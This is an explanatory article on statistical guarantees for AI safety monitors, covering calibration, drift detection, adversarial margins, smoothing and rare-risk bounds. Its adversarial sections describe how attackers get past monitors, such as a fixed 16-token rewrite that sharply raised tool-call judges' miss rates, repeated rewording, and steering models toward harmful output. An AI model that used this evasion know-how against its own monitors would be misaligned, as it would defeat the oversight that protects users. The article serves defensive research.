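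A 30% risk at each step is a weak limit, though. Trakas and colleagues also bound the chance that the robot leaves the safe set at any time during a run. With these settings, that bound reaches 100% five steps after the first certificate becomes possible. Most exceedances are harmless, because the robot is usually some way from a wall. Certifying the delivery robot's limit of about one in 100,000 per step would take more than eight hours of driving without an exceedance.

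### The fallback and the bound on rising risk

Live testing makes the safeguard less restrictive, but it doesn't replace the worst-case bound, because the guarantee still relies on a full margin that never fails and always leaves a permitted command.

A request monitor is certain to catch every dangerous request only if it blocks all requests. An operator with a 1% miss target would have to start with that setting and keep it until at least 299 dangerous requests had been labelled. At 100 dangerous requests a day, the service would block everything for about three days, even if someone labelled each one as it arrived.

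The guarantee also assumes a known limit on how fast the risk can rise. Engineers can derive part of this limit from the robot's dynamics, but they also have to know or estimate how quickly the disturbances can change. Trakas and colleagues designed the disturbances in their simulation, so they could supply a correct limit. The saving depends heavily on the limit, and the loosest one reduced the margin by only 3%. They also found that entering smaller limits improved performance, which might tempt an engineer to understate them, but the guarantee no longer holds if the true risk rises faster than the limit entered. Such a limit seems hard for an operator to obtain for a language model, because a newly published jailbreak can change the miss rate overnight.

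### Correcting the threshold after each error

Adaptive conformal inference needs neither a safe fallback nor a limit on change. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, update a working error rate after every case:

new working rate = old working rate + γ(α − err).

Here α is the target error rate, err is 1 after an error and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size. The working rate replaces the target in the ordinary conformal formula, so a lower working rate gives a stricter threshold. With a target of 10% and the paper's step size of 0.005, each error lowers the working rate by 0.45 percentage points and each success raises it by 0.05, so nine successes cancel one error.

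If the working rate falls below zero, the threshold becomes so strict that no error is possible, which for a monitor means blocking everything. If it rises above 100%, every case is an error. The working rate therefore can't drift far outside the range from 0 to 1, and errors and successes have to balance. Over T cases, this gives

|share of errors − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT),

where α₁ is the starting rate. The bound holds for any sequence of data, however the distribution changes.

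The bound is loose for a monitor with a low target. With a 1% target and the same step size, the right-hand side is 199/T. After 100 days with 100 labelled dangerous requests a day, the bound still allows a miss rate of almost 3%. Lowering that limit to 2% would take 19,900 such requests, or 199 days.

Gibbs and Candès applied the method to daily stock-market volatility, where the true value is known a day later. They show results for four stocks, chosen from 12 because a fixed method clearly failed on them. The adaptive method kept its coverage close to 90% over two-year windows. It also held up for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, when the fixed method failed.

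The guarantee limits the number of errors but not when they happen. From a working rate of 10%, 23 errors can occur in a row before the rate falls below zero. After 1,800 successes in a row, the working rate reaches 100%, and more than 200 consecutive errors can follow. A robot could be safe in empty corridors, fail repeatedly in crowded ones, and still meet its target average error rate. This is why adaptive conformal inference with a target average exceedance rate of 30% can still exceed a 30% risk at some point in nearly every run in the maze.

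### Recalibrating as labelled examples accumulate

An operator who collects new dangerous examples every month will want to recalibrate each time. A high-confidence guarantee covers one calibration set of a fixed size, so the chance that at least one monthly threshold is too lenient can grow with every recalibration. In *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control*, Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro (2026) provide a guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true error rate stays at or below the target at every calibration size simultaneously.

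The rule picks the most lenient threshold whose measured error rate is below the target by at least a correction term. With n calibration examples, this term shrinks roughly as √(log log n / n). If a fixed schedule of corrections shrinks faster than this, the true miss rate will provably exceed the target at some value of n, with probability one.

For a 1% miss target and 95% confidence, the formula from Hultberg and colleagues blocks everything until the operator has 718 dangerous examples, compared with 299 for a single calibration. With 5,000 examples, it allows 24 misses, compared with 38 for a single high-confidence calibration and 49 for the average guarantee. The examples must be independent, correctly labelled and drawn from one distribution. There is also a version for shifted data, but the operator must know the likelihood ratios. The method can therefore handle a growing data set,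 but not an unknown change in the requests.

### Detecting a change in the inputs

An operator without labels can at least test whether the inputs have changed. A conformal test martingale ranks each new score among all the earlier ones. If the scores are exchangeable, every rank is equally likely, so betting on high or low ranks has no expected profit. The operator raises an alarm when the bets have multiplied the starting stake by twenty.

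Some changes are harmless. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hospital model that predicts sepsis. No alarm is needed if more of the patients are young adults, for whom the model already predicts well, but a new microbe that makes children severely ill is a reason to retrain it. The method weights past cases by estimated likelihood ratios, so its betting test detects only changes that the weights don't explain. A second betting test uses the inputs alone. If only the first test detects a change, the inputs look the same but their relation to the outcomes has changed. The first test needs outcome labels, so this diagnosis isn't possible from unlabelled traffic.

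When each score is ranked against all earlier ones, scores from after a shift join the comparison pool, and later scores start to look normal. Comparing every score with a fixed reference set avoids this, but a finite reference set only approximates the true distribution, and a gambler could profit from the error. An earlier method therefore charges the gambler a fee for each bet. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) instead works out the exact distribution of the next rank, given the earlier ranks.

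During a long quiet period, fees reduce the gambler's money, which delays the alarm when a shift finally comes. In *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026) divide the first dollar among many gamblers, one for each possible starting time. Each gambler's share stays untouched until that time, so the one who starts just after the shift has lost nothing to fees. In a test with 8,000 clean photographs followed by distorted ones, the median delay was 51 photographs, compared with 245 for the earlier method. Liu and colleagues also prove that if a detector limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, its delay must grow at least with the logarithm of the time before the shift.

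### Shift detection on safety classifiers

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tests a simpler detector on four classifiers, including Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma. The detector compares the distribution of the latest 100 or 200 scores with a frozen reference and raises an alarm when the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions crosses a threshold. Leong set the threshold using fifty streams without a shift, so the false-alarm rate is an empirical estimate with no anytime-valid guarantee.

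Each of the 800 test streams had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from a different source, such as paraphrased harmful requests or public jailbreaks. In 86.8% of cases, the detector raised its alarm after the change and raised none on a matching stream without a change. The remaining cases all involved false alarms, because the detector eventually raised an alarm on every shifted stream. With the 100-score window, the average delay was 39.7 prompts.

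These were large changes, because most of the new prompts were harmful and the reference prompts were not. The test shows that the detector responds to a change in scores, but not whether it can detect a loss of accuracy. In a simulation with smaller changes, harmful prompts had to make up 20% of the traffic before the detector caught the change in 80% of streams. Detectors that add up small deviations over time reached the same detection rate when harmful prompts made up 4% of the traffic, after more than 900 prompts. If only one request in 100,000 is dangerous, doubling that rate adds 0.001 percentage points to the dangerous share of traffic, which is far too little for any of these detectors to catch.

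Ordinary variety in harmless traffic is much easier to detect, and it causes false alarms. When Leong replaced the uniform harmless prompts with a mixture from five sources, including code and creative writing, one classifier's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating on the mixture lowered the rate to 2.6%.

After an alarm, Leong's system tries to correct the conformal threshold with estimated likelihood ratios, but this failed for three of the four classifiers. The model that estimates the ratios had hundreds or thousands of features for each prompt, so it could separate old prompts from new ones perfectly. It therefore gave every calibration case the lowest permitted weight, and because the weights were all equal, they made no correction. The usual diagnostic, effective sample size, does not detect this failure because it is highest when all weights are equal.

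Reducing the features to 32 raised coverage on the public jailbreaks from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma, close to the 90% target. Leong didn't repeat this test on the other shifts. No theorem guarantees the improvement, because the calibration set contained only harmless prompts and the new set contained only prompts labelled harmful.

### When nobody labels the misses

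A robot can measure its own barrier loss, and a volatility forecast can be checked against the true value the next day, but a chatbot monitor gets no such feedback when it lets a dangerous request through. If reviewers check only the requests that raised an alarm, every dangerous request they find is one the monitor caught. Adaptive conformal inference would then record only successes and loosen the threshold after each one, so the monitor would become steadily more lenient while its recorded miss rate stayed at zero.

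Operators can instead adjust the threshold to keep the alarm rate constant, which requires no labels. Atarmla (2026), in *The Price of Self-Calibration*, analyses a rule that raises the threshold after each alarm and lowers it slightly after each quiet step:

new threshold = old threshold + η(alarm − α).

Here alarm is 1 or 0, α is the target alarm rate and η controls how fast the threshold adapts. Adding up the updates shows that the number of alarms above target always equals the total change in the threshold divided by η. The alarm rate therefore returns to its target whenever the threshold settles, even if the monitor no longer catches anything dangerous.

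Atarmla's simulations used a target alarm rate of 10% and an η of 0.05, with scores measured in standard deviations of their normal variation. A sudden rise of 3 standard deviations produced 60 extra alarms before the alarm rate returned to normal. A steady rise of 0.001 standard deviations per step, which would add up to 8 after 8,000 steps, increased the alarm rate only to 12%, however far the scores had moved.

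Suppose the operator with 10 million requests a day keeps adjusting the threshold to flag 0.05% of them, or 5,000. If dangerous requests gradually increase from 100 to 10,000 a day, the monitor will still flag only 5,000 requests a day, so it will miss at least half of the dangerous ones.

A cleverer rule can't fully solve this problem. Suppose a detector must stay within its false-alarm limit under every harmless drift of up to v per step, in either direction. If a harmless change lowers the scores by v per step while a fault raises them by 2v, the scores rise by v, exactly as they would under a permitted drift. The detector can't raise an alarm in this case more often than its false-alarm limit allows. Atarmla proves that this holds for every fault that moves at up to twice the tolerated speed and for any detection rule, including anytime-valid ones. This is a worst-case result, so an operator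 with good reason to rule out a harmless drift that offsets a fault could do better. Slower adaptation narrows the range of faults that the monitor absorbs, but it adds false alarms after every legitimate change.

The operator could avoid this circularity by having people label a random sample of the requests that raised no alarm. With a 1% miss rate, about one dangerous request a day gets through, so checking 100,000 requests a day would turn up one miss every 100 days. If the monitor began to miss half of the dangerous requests, the same check would turn up one about every two days. The check would probably reveal a failure that large within a week, but it would take many months to tell a 1% miss rate from a 2% one.

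## Can a margin hold against an attacker who adapts to it?

An adaptive attacker rewords a request because the monitor stopped the last version, whereas most shifts in traffic are unrelated to the monitor. Such attackers have repeatedly got past deployed classifiers. A margin can allow for them only if something limits what they can change and the operator can prove how much those changes could raise the miss rate.

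An attacker who keeps only the wordings that get through is selecting requests for their low scores, so those requests are no longer exchangeable with the calibration requests. Suppose a monitor misses exactly 1% of dangerous requests, and an attacker tries independent wordings that are as hard to detect as the calibration requests. The probability that at least one gets through is 63% after 100 attempts and 95% after 300. An attacker who learns from each failure will need fewer attempts. Once a wording succeeds, the attacker can reuse it and the monitor will miss it every time, so the 1% miss rate is correct for each independent attempt but not for the wordings the attacker keeps.

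### A limit on what the attacker can change

Ray extends the calibration of tool-call gates to an attacker with a fixed budget. The attacker knows how the judge scores calls and where the threshold is, and may alter the text the judge reads, for example by inserting a limited number of tokens, without changing the tool call or its effects. Let η (eta) be the most that any permitted alteration can add to the miss rate, at any threshold.

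Suppose an agent makes H calls in an episode, and the operator accepts a probability of δ that at least one dangerous call gets through. Without an attacker, the operator would calibrate for a miss rate of δ/H per call. The attacker can raise that to δ/H + η at most. Adding this up over all H calls gives

risk per episode ≤ H(δ/H + η) = δ + Hη.

Calibrating for a miss rate of δ/H − η instead brings the risk back to δ. (The displaced share in an ambiguity set used up part of the permitted miss rate in the same way.) For a 5% risk over ten calls, δ/H is 0.5%:

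| Largest rise η, percentage points | Risk bound without correction | Corrected target per call | Fewest dangerous examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0.5% | 199 |
| 0.1 | 6% | 0.4% | 249 |
| 0.4 | 9% | 0.1% | 999 |
| 0.49 | 9.9% | 0.01% | 9,999 |
| 0.5 or more | 10% or more | None | Block everything |

The operator therefore has to verify that η is below half a percentage point. The bound is also not overly cautious. With an η of 2 points, it gives a risk of 25%, while the true risk is 22% if all ten calls are dangerous, the misses are independent and the attacker achieves the full 2 points on each call.

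### What one fixed rewrite did

Ray added the same 16 tokens to each of AgentDojo's 35 attacker goals and scored them with 11 judges, at a threshold of 0.5. The miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of the judges. Gemma-2-9B went from missing 23% to missing 80%, and Nova-Pro from 11% to 71%. The results for the other three were inconclusive, and two of them missed somewhat fewer goals with the tokens added. The lower ends of the confidence intervals for the eight rises were all at least 2.7 points, more than five times what the ten-call example allows.

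A threshold of 0.5 is lenient for these judges, which missed 11% to 29% of the goals before the rewrite. A stricter threshold might limit the attacker more, and η is zero at the block-all threshold. Ray therefore doesn't treat the experiment as a test of whether calibration with a margin would work. Ray did use a calibrated threshold in a smaller test on the 60 labelled tool calls. A 3B judge calibrated for a 10% miss rate missed 3.7% of the dangerous calls before any rewrite and 88.9% after the most effective rewrite Ray tried.

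These measurements give only a lower bound on η, the largest rise over all permitted alterations. Each test tries one alteration, so further tests can raise the estimate but never show that it is high enough. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁸⁰ possible 16-token sequences, and a different one might well defeat the three judges that showed no clear rise. An engineer who estimates a function's norm from measurements has the same problem.

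Some rules avoid the problem because software can check them exactly. If a gate enforces a daily spending limit for each recipient by adding up the payments, inserted text can't change the total. Ray recommends such rules wherever possible. Questions that only a classifier can answer, such as whether an email contains private information, need a verified η.

### Adding noise before scoring

Randomized smoothing can put a proven upper limit on the damage. The monitor adds random noise to each input and scores the noisy copy. Two inputs that are close together produce nearly the same distribution of noisy copies, so their alarm probabilities can't differ much, whatever the classifier does.

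Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2025), in *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust*, apply this to conformal thresholds. Every calibration case and every new case gets one draw of Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Since the noise treats all cases alike, they remain exchangeable, and the usual threshold keeps the miss rate on unaltered inputs at or below α. If an attacker then moves the new input by a distance of at most r, the miss rate is at most

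Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + r/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For a 1% target and an r of half of σ, this gives 3.4%. To keep the miss rate at 1% under attack, the operator would have to calibrate for 0.24%, which takes about 425 dangerous examples instead of 99. If r equals σ, the target falls to 0.044% and the number of examples rises to about 2,270.

This correction can be much smaller than the one in Ray's formula, which subtracts a single η that must hold at every threshold. When r is half of σ, the miss rate could rise by almost 20 points under the noise argument at a threshold that misses 40% of dangerous cases. Because η must cover that rise, Ray's formula would require blocking everything. The possible rise is far smaller at strict thresholds, so the smoothing formula makes a smaller correction there.

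The guarantee holds on average over both the noise and the cases. The monitor must draw new noise for every input, because an attacker who knew the noise in advance could design an input to get past the monitor. But new noise also gives someone another chance each time they resubmit the same request.

Earlier versions were too slow for a monitor that must score every request. According to *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* (2024), the first smoothed method, from 2021, moved the threshold by the most that an attacker could change a smoothed score. A smoothed score is an average over many noisy copies of an input, and a computer can only estimate that average. *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (2024) reports that once the method allowed for the estimation error, it often produced trivial prediction sets, which correspond to a threshold that blocks every request.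 *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) reduced the number of copies from about 10,000 to a few hundred or fewer. A large image classifier takes under three minutes to process 5,000 images with one copy of each, compared with almost six hours with 128 copies of each.

Zargarbashi and colleagues also tested the method on a miss rate. The task was to mark the cars in street photographs while missing at most 15% of their pixels on average. Cars filled 5.4% of the average picture. The ordinary threshold marked 8.3% of it, and the threshold that allowed for a small attack marked 11.0%.

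### Why text is harder

A token can't be changed slightly, as a pixel can, so noise for text has to delete, mask or replace whole tokens. Suppose a monitor deletes each token with probability 90% before it scores a request, and an attacker has inserted d tokens. With probability 0.9ᵈ, the noise removes all the inserted tokens, and the remaining text is distributed as it would have been without the attack. The catch rate can therefore fall by at most 1 − 0.9ᵈ, which is 10 percentage points for one token, 41 for five and 81 for 16. To guarantee a fall of less than half a point against 16 tokens, the monitor would have to delete all but about one token in 3,200, which would leave it almost nothing to classify.

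Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, explain the mathematical difference. The proof uses the ratio of each noisy copy's likelihood under the altered input to its likelihood under the original. This ratio varies continuously with Gaussian noise, which leads to a simple formula, but it jumps with tokens, so a computer has to sort the possible noisy texts by their ratios to find the worst case. Their method certifies "unsafe" verdicts from a filter that reads text and images together, against a stated number of token changes combined with a limited change to the image. Separate certificates for the text and the image wouldn't be enough, because an attacker could change both within their limits and still reverse the verdict.

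Certificates for text cover very small changes. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) sorted news articles into four topics and measured how often they could certify that inserted tokens would not change the result. The full certificate scores many noisy copies of each article. A faster substitute scores only one copy when it certifies. Conformal risk control limits how often the substitute wrongly approves a result that an attacker has changed, here to 5% of articles on average.

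| Tokens inserted | Articles certified, full method | Articles certified, fast method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.3% | 70.7% |
| 2 | 77.9% | 45.2% |
| 3 | 61.8% | 23.9% |
| 4 | 38.8% | 10.3% |
| 5 | 14.6% | 4.5% |

Ray's rewrite inserted 16 tokens, but rephrasing a whole paragraph changes many more. Sorting news is also easier than recognising disguised requests. *CluCERT* (2025) instead certifies language models against replacing words with synonyms, which is closer to how people reword a sentence but doesn't cover new sentence structure, added context or translation.

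Zargarbashi and colleagues also require the unaltered input to be exchangeable with the calibration data, so the attacker may alter a request but may not choose which requests arrive. The guarantee does not cover an attacker who writes a new kind of request from scratch, even if no certificate would count that request as an altered version of anything.

### Certifying regions inside the classifier

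In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) avoid measuring distances between texts by working with the classifier's internal representation. The last hidden layer turns each prompt into a list of numbers x. The final step calculates w · x + b, where w is a list of weights and b is a constant, and converts the result into a score between 0 and 1. A larger result gives a higher score. The researchers draw a box around the representations of known harmful prompts and check whether every point in the box scores above the threshold.

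The check needs only one calculation, because the lowest score occurs where each coordinate with a positive weight is at its minimum and each coordinate with a negative weight is at its maximum. Suppose the weights are 2 and −1, b is zero, and the threshold is 0.5. If the first coordinate runs from 1 to 3 and the second from 0 to 1, the lowest weighted sum is 2 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 1, which gives a score of 0.73, so the whole box is certified. If the first coordinate could fall to 0, the lowest sum would be −1 and the score 0.27, so the certificate would fail.

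Kezins and colleagues trained three classifiers for toxic language, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, and built boxes from 10,000 toxic prompts. Every configuration failed for all three, including those with several smaller boxes. But some of the prompts used to build the boxes had scores between 0.002 and 0.070. A box that contains even one prompt the classifier misses must fail, so these failures may be little more than ordinary misses.

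A successful certificate for the strongest classifier, the Llama classifier, would also have left out most new toxic prompts. This classifier caught all 100 toxic prompts in a separate test, but only 23% of such prompts fell inside its single box, and at most 28% fell inside the smaller ones. These prompts came from the same collection, and nobody had reworded them to avoid detection.

A second method replaces the boxes with Gaussian distributions fitted to the representations, and calculates how much of each distribution lies above the threshold. That share was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. BERT reached 100% at a stricter threshold, but it then also flagged 59 of 100 harmless prompts. These percentages are averages over the fitted distribution, and an attacker would aim for the part below the threshold.

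Neither method provides the η that Ray's formula requires. To obtain it, someone would have to prove that every permitted rewording of a harmful prompt leads to a representation inside the certified region. Kezins and colleagues verify only the final step, not the layers that turn text into representations. Kinds of harm missing from the 10,000 prompts have no certified region.

### Red-teaming hours as evidence

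Without a verified η, developers rely on red-teaming, in which people try to break the safeguard before attackers do. Cunningham and colleagues offered testers rewards for getting past Anthropic's classifiers. The testers looked for a single strategy that would work on eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A strategy counted as a high-risk flaw if it answered more than five of them, each with at least half the detail that an unprotected model gives. The results for three earlier systems were:

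| System | Test queries | High-risk flaws | Flaws per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for inputs and outputs | 695,000 | 13 | 19 |
| One classifier that reads outputs together with inputs | 226,000 | 2 | 9 |
| Two-stage version of that classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 9 |

The drop from 19 to 9 is weaker evidence than it looks. If the first two systems had the same underlying rate and queries were independent attempts, the 15 flaws would split at least this favourably to the second system by chance about a quarter of the time.

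The final system, which adds the signals from the model's internal activations, had the lowest rate of flaws of the systems tested. In more than 1,700 hours, no tester found a strategy that got it to answer all eight questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. The system flagged only 0.05% of production traffic, compared with 0.38% for the original Constitutional Classifiers, so its robustness didn't come from blocking more harmless requests.

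None of these figures is a miss rate, because the testers' queries included many failed attempts on the way to each flaw, and anyone with a working strategy can reuse it. Hours of effort are a better guide to how hard an attack is. If testers found complete strategies at a constant rate, 1,700 hours without one would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with one every 570 hours, which is an amount of work a determined group could do.

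Attacks that get past the classifier can also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues measured this for two attacks on Claude Opus 4, using a test of difficult science questions. Accuracy fell from 74% to 32% with one attack and to 49% with the other. The size of the gap between the two attacks concerns them because it suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy less.

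The result for the two-stage version depended heavily on who tested it. Nobody in the reward programme found a strategy that drew nearly fully detailed answers to all eight questions. Experts outside the programme found strategies that worked across the questions, but they needed substantial effort and automated tools. An operator who relies on red-teaming therefore has to judge whether real attackers will have more skill, time or computing power than the testers.

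## Can finite data bound the chance of a rare catastrophe?

The service in the running example receives 36,500 dangerous requests a year, so a miss rate of 1% lets through about 365. If a single miss could cause a disaster, the operator might accept an average of no more than 0.1 misses a year, which requires a miss rate below about 2.7 in a million. Direct testing can establish such a rate, but only with an enormous number of test cases. Several newer methods can assess small probabilities with far less data, but most give estimates rather than bounds, and none can detect a kind of dangerous input that its test prompts leave out.

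### The rule of three

If a monitor catches all n independent dangerous requests in a test, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate p is the value at which (1 − p)ⁿ equals 5%. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

np ≈ −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

If a monitor catches all n dangerous requests in a test, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It approximates the equation that gives the minimum calibration sizes for 95% confidence, such as 299 for a 1% target. For a bound of 2.7 in a million, the monitor has to catch all of about 1.1 million dangerous requests. If it misses one, the operator needs about 1.7 million in total.

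The service would take 30 years to receive 1.1 million dangerous requests, and a busier or quieter service would take just as long. If a service receives N dangerous requests a year, the target miss rate is 0.1/N, so the test requires 3N/0.1 = 30N cases, or 30 years' worth. If only one dangerous request in a thousand could lead to a catastrophe, the operator needs about 1,100 requests of that kind, which also take 30 years to collect. Experts could write 1,100 examples far more easily than 1.1 million, but their examples might not resemble real requests.

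### Limits that software engineers found

Aircraft engineers faced this problem decades ago. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, discuss a requirement that airliners have fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. They consider this requirement reasonable because, even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

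In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test a system with a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. One copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. Ten thousand copies running in parallel would take an average of 114 years to produce one.

Fixing faults during the test doesn't shorten it enough. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a command-and-control system whose engineers repaired it after each failure. After 40 failures, the system had run for 22 times the expected time to the next failure, and after 130 failures, for 70 times. Faults that cause frequent failures appear first, so each later repair removes a rarer fault and improves the system less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only once in roughly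 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, which weakens the evidence collected before it. Retraining a classifier can also weaken earlier evidence, because it can change the score of every request.

Butler and Finelli found that slow systems are an exception. If a system receives one input a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 16 days. A request monitor is closer to this case than to an aircraft, because dangerous requests arrive at 100 a day and a computer can score them much faster. The operator has enough computing time but too few labelled dangerous requests that resemble real ones. Littlewood and Strigini insist that test inputs resemble real ones, and in 1993 they knew of no way to predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another.

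### Can prior evidence replace testing?

A Bayesian would object that the operator already knows how the monitor works and how earlier versions performed, and that a prior distribution can include this knowledge.

A prior that treats all miss rates as equally likely adds only as much information as one extra test. Under this prior, a monitor that has caught n requests in a row catches the next n with probability (n + 1)/(2n + 1). So even after 1.1 million catches in a row, the chance of catching the next 1.1 million is only about one half.

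A confident prior helps more. Suppose the operator is 90% sure that the monitor never misses, and otherwise expects a miss rate of one in 10,000. After 10,000 catches in a row, Bayes' rule raises the 90% to 96%. If the alternative miss rate is one in 100,000, the same test raises it only to 91%, yet that rate would still mean 0.37 misses a year, almost four times the target. Ten thousand tests can largely rule out a monitor that is far too weak, but they hardly distinguish a perfect monitor from one that is slightly too weak, so on that question the operator's confidence comes from the prior.

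Littlewood and Strigini concluded that engineers can demonstrate higher reliability by combining several kinds of evidence, but not enough to meet the most demanding requirements. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate very high reliability.

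### Why miss rates don't multiply

Operators often put several safeguards in a row, but multiplying their miss rates gives the combined miss rate only if their misses are independent. If two monitors each miss 1% of dangerous requests independently, both miss the same request 0.01% of the time. But suppose 10% of dangerous requests are in Welsh, and each monitor misses 10% of those and none of the others. Each still misses 1% overall. Even if their misses are independent among Welsh requests, both miss 0.1% of all dangerous requests, ten times the product of their overall miss rates. If they miss exactly the same requests, the combined miss rate is 1%, the same as with one monitor.

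The joint miss rate of two monitors is the product of their miss rates plus the covariance of their misses. The covariance is positive when the same requests are hard for both monitors, which is probably the case for two classifiers trained on similar examples. *Modelling software design diversity*, by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, reports evidence that separately designed versions of a program are more reliable together than one version alone, but experts don't agree on how much more.

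Butler and Finelli argue that experiments can't justify the assumption of independence at very low failure rates. For example, to bound the two monitors' joint miss rate at 0.01% directly, the operator needs about 30,000 dangerous requests, none of which gets past both. The operator could instead show that the second monitor misses at most 1% of what the first one misses. That takes 299 requests that the first monitor missed, and if the first monitor misses 1% of dangerous requests, the operator must still collect about 30,000 of them to find those 299.

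*Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes a design for which an assessor can calculate the risk by simple arithmetic. Engineers make one layer so simple that it may have no faults at all, such as a rule that adds up payments. Suppose they put the chance that the rule has a fault at 1%, and the other layer is known to miss 1% of dangerous requests. Both layers can fail together only if the rule has a fault, so the chance of a joint failure is at most 1% of 1%, or 0.01%, however closely the failures are related. This figure expresses what the assessor can believe, and the true failure rate may be different. If the rule does have a fault, up to 1% of dangerous requests could get past both layers.

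### Rare answers to a known prompt

A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a prompt it usually refuses may sometimes produce a harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful questions to five models, without any jailbreak. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, it answered 1.6% of the questions harmfully. When the researchers drew 10,000 answers to each question, at least one was harmful for 74% of the questions. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0% to 27.1%.

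These figures are for models without a monitor. An operator could measure a complete system the same way by counting only the harmful answers that get past the monitor.

Ordinary sampling becomes slow when harmful answers are very rare. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, which draws answers from a second model that produces harm more often and then corrects for the difference. To make this unsafe model, they add a vector to the original model's hidden states that pushes it towards harmful answers. They multiply each harmful answer by a weight,

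weight = probability under the original model / probability under the unsafe model,

and average over all the answers, counting harmless ones as zero. If half of the unsafe model's answers are harmful and each has a weight of 1/5,000, the estimated probability of harm is one in 10,000.

The estimate is correct on average over many runs if the unsafe model can produce every answer that the original can, but the estimate from a single run can still be far too low. Suppose the original model gives another kind of harmful answer once in 10,000 times, and the unsafe model gives it no more often. A run of 500 samples then has only a 5% chance of including that kind, and if it doesn't, the estimate leaves that kind out. Angell and colleagues reduce this risk by mixing the two models' probabilities and by letting the original model take over after the first few tokens. They choose the mixture and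 the steering strength to keep the estimates stable.

Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers. For example, 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The comparison left out questions for which 10,000 ordinary samples contained no harmful answer, so it doesn't test the smallest estimates, some of them below one in a billion. The method also requires access to the model's weights and relies on an automated judge of harm. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) object in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that deliberately inducing many severe failures could be dangerous, even during an evaluation.

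The result applies to only one wording of a question. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each question 25 times without trying to defeat the safety training. For one question about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from about one in a million with the original wording to 19% with the worst rewording.

### Bounds for a known prompt

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) calculates a bound instead of an estimate. It treats all possible answers to a prompt as a tree in which each branch adds a token. The model gives each token's probability, so the probability of a partial answer is the product of the probabilities along its path.

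Harm is defined so that a harmful beginning makes every continuation harmful. When the search reaches such a beginning, it can count that branch's whole probability without exploring further. The total probability of the harmful branches found so far is a lower bound on the true probability of harm, and more searching can only raise this bound. A direction in the model's hidden states guides the search towards likely harm. If the direction is a poor guide, the bound is less useful but still correct.

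In one test, the researchers asked Llama 3.2 3B for the ingredients of an explosive and counted an answer as harmful if it named any of three chemicals. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, the tree search proved that the probability of harm was at least four in ten million. Ordinary sampling with the same budget found no harmful answers, and the Clopper–Pearson interval ran from 0 to 5.2%. The true probability could therefore lie anywhere from four in ten million to 5.2%, which differ by a factor of more than 100,000.

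The lower bound can show that a model is dangerous but never that it is safe. For an assurance of safety, the operator needs the upper bound, which in four experiments of this kind was between 3.8% and 28%. It was high because 1,000 tokens make only a few dozen answers at most settings. (With a two-sided 95% interval, the bound after n harmless answers is about 3.7/n, slightly above the rule of three.)

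In principle, a tree search can also produce an upper bound on the chance of a harmful answer, by subtracting from 1 the total probability of the harmless answers it has completed. *Beaver* explores possible outputs to maintain provable bounds on how often a model satisfies a constraint. But for an upper bound of one in a million, the search has to complete harmless answers with a total probability of 99.9999%, and when answers are long, that probability is spread over an enormous number of them.

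For a single prompt, simple sampling may be more practical. If an operator draws three million answers and none is harmful, the rule of three gives an upper bound of one in a million on the probability of a harmful answer. This requires a reliable automated judge, but the computing is feasible. It is harder to bound the risk across the many different prompts that users send.

### Bounds for new prompts

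Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, predict a minimum number of answers a model will give to a new prompt before the first unsafe one. They want the true number to be at least this minimum for 90% of new prompts. They make the prediction with a regression model and correct it using a calibration set, much as in conformal prediction.

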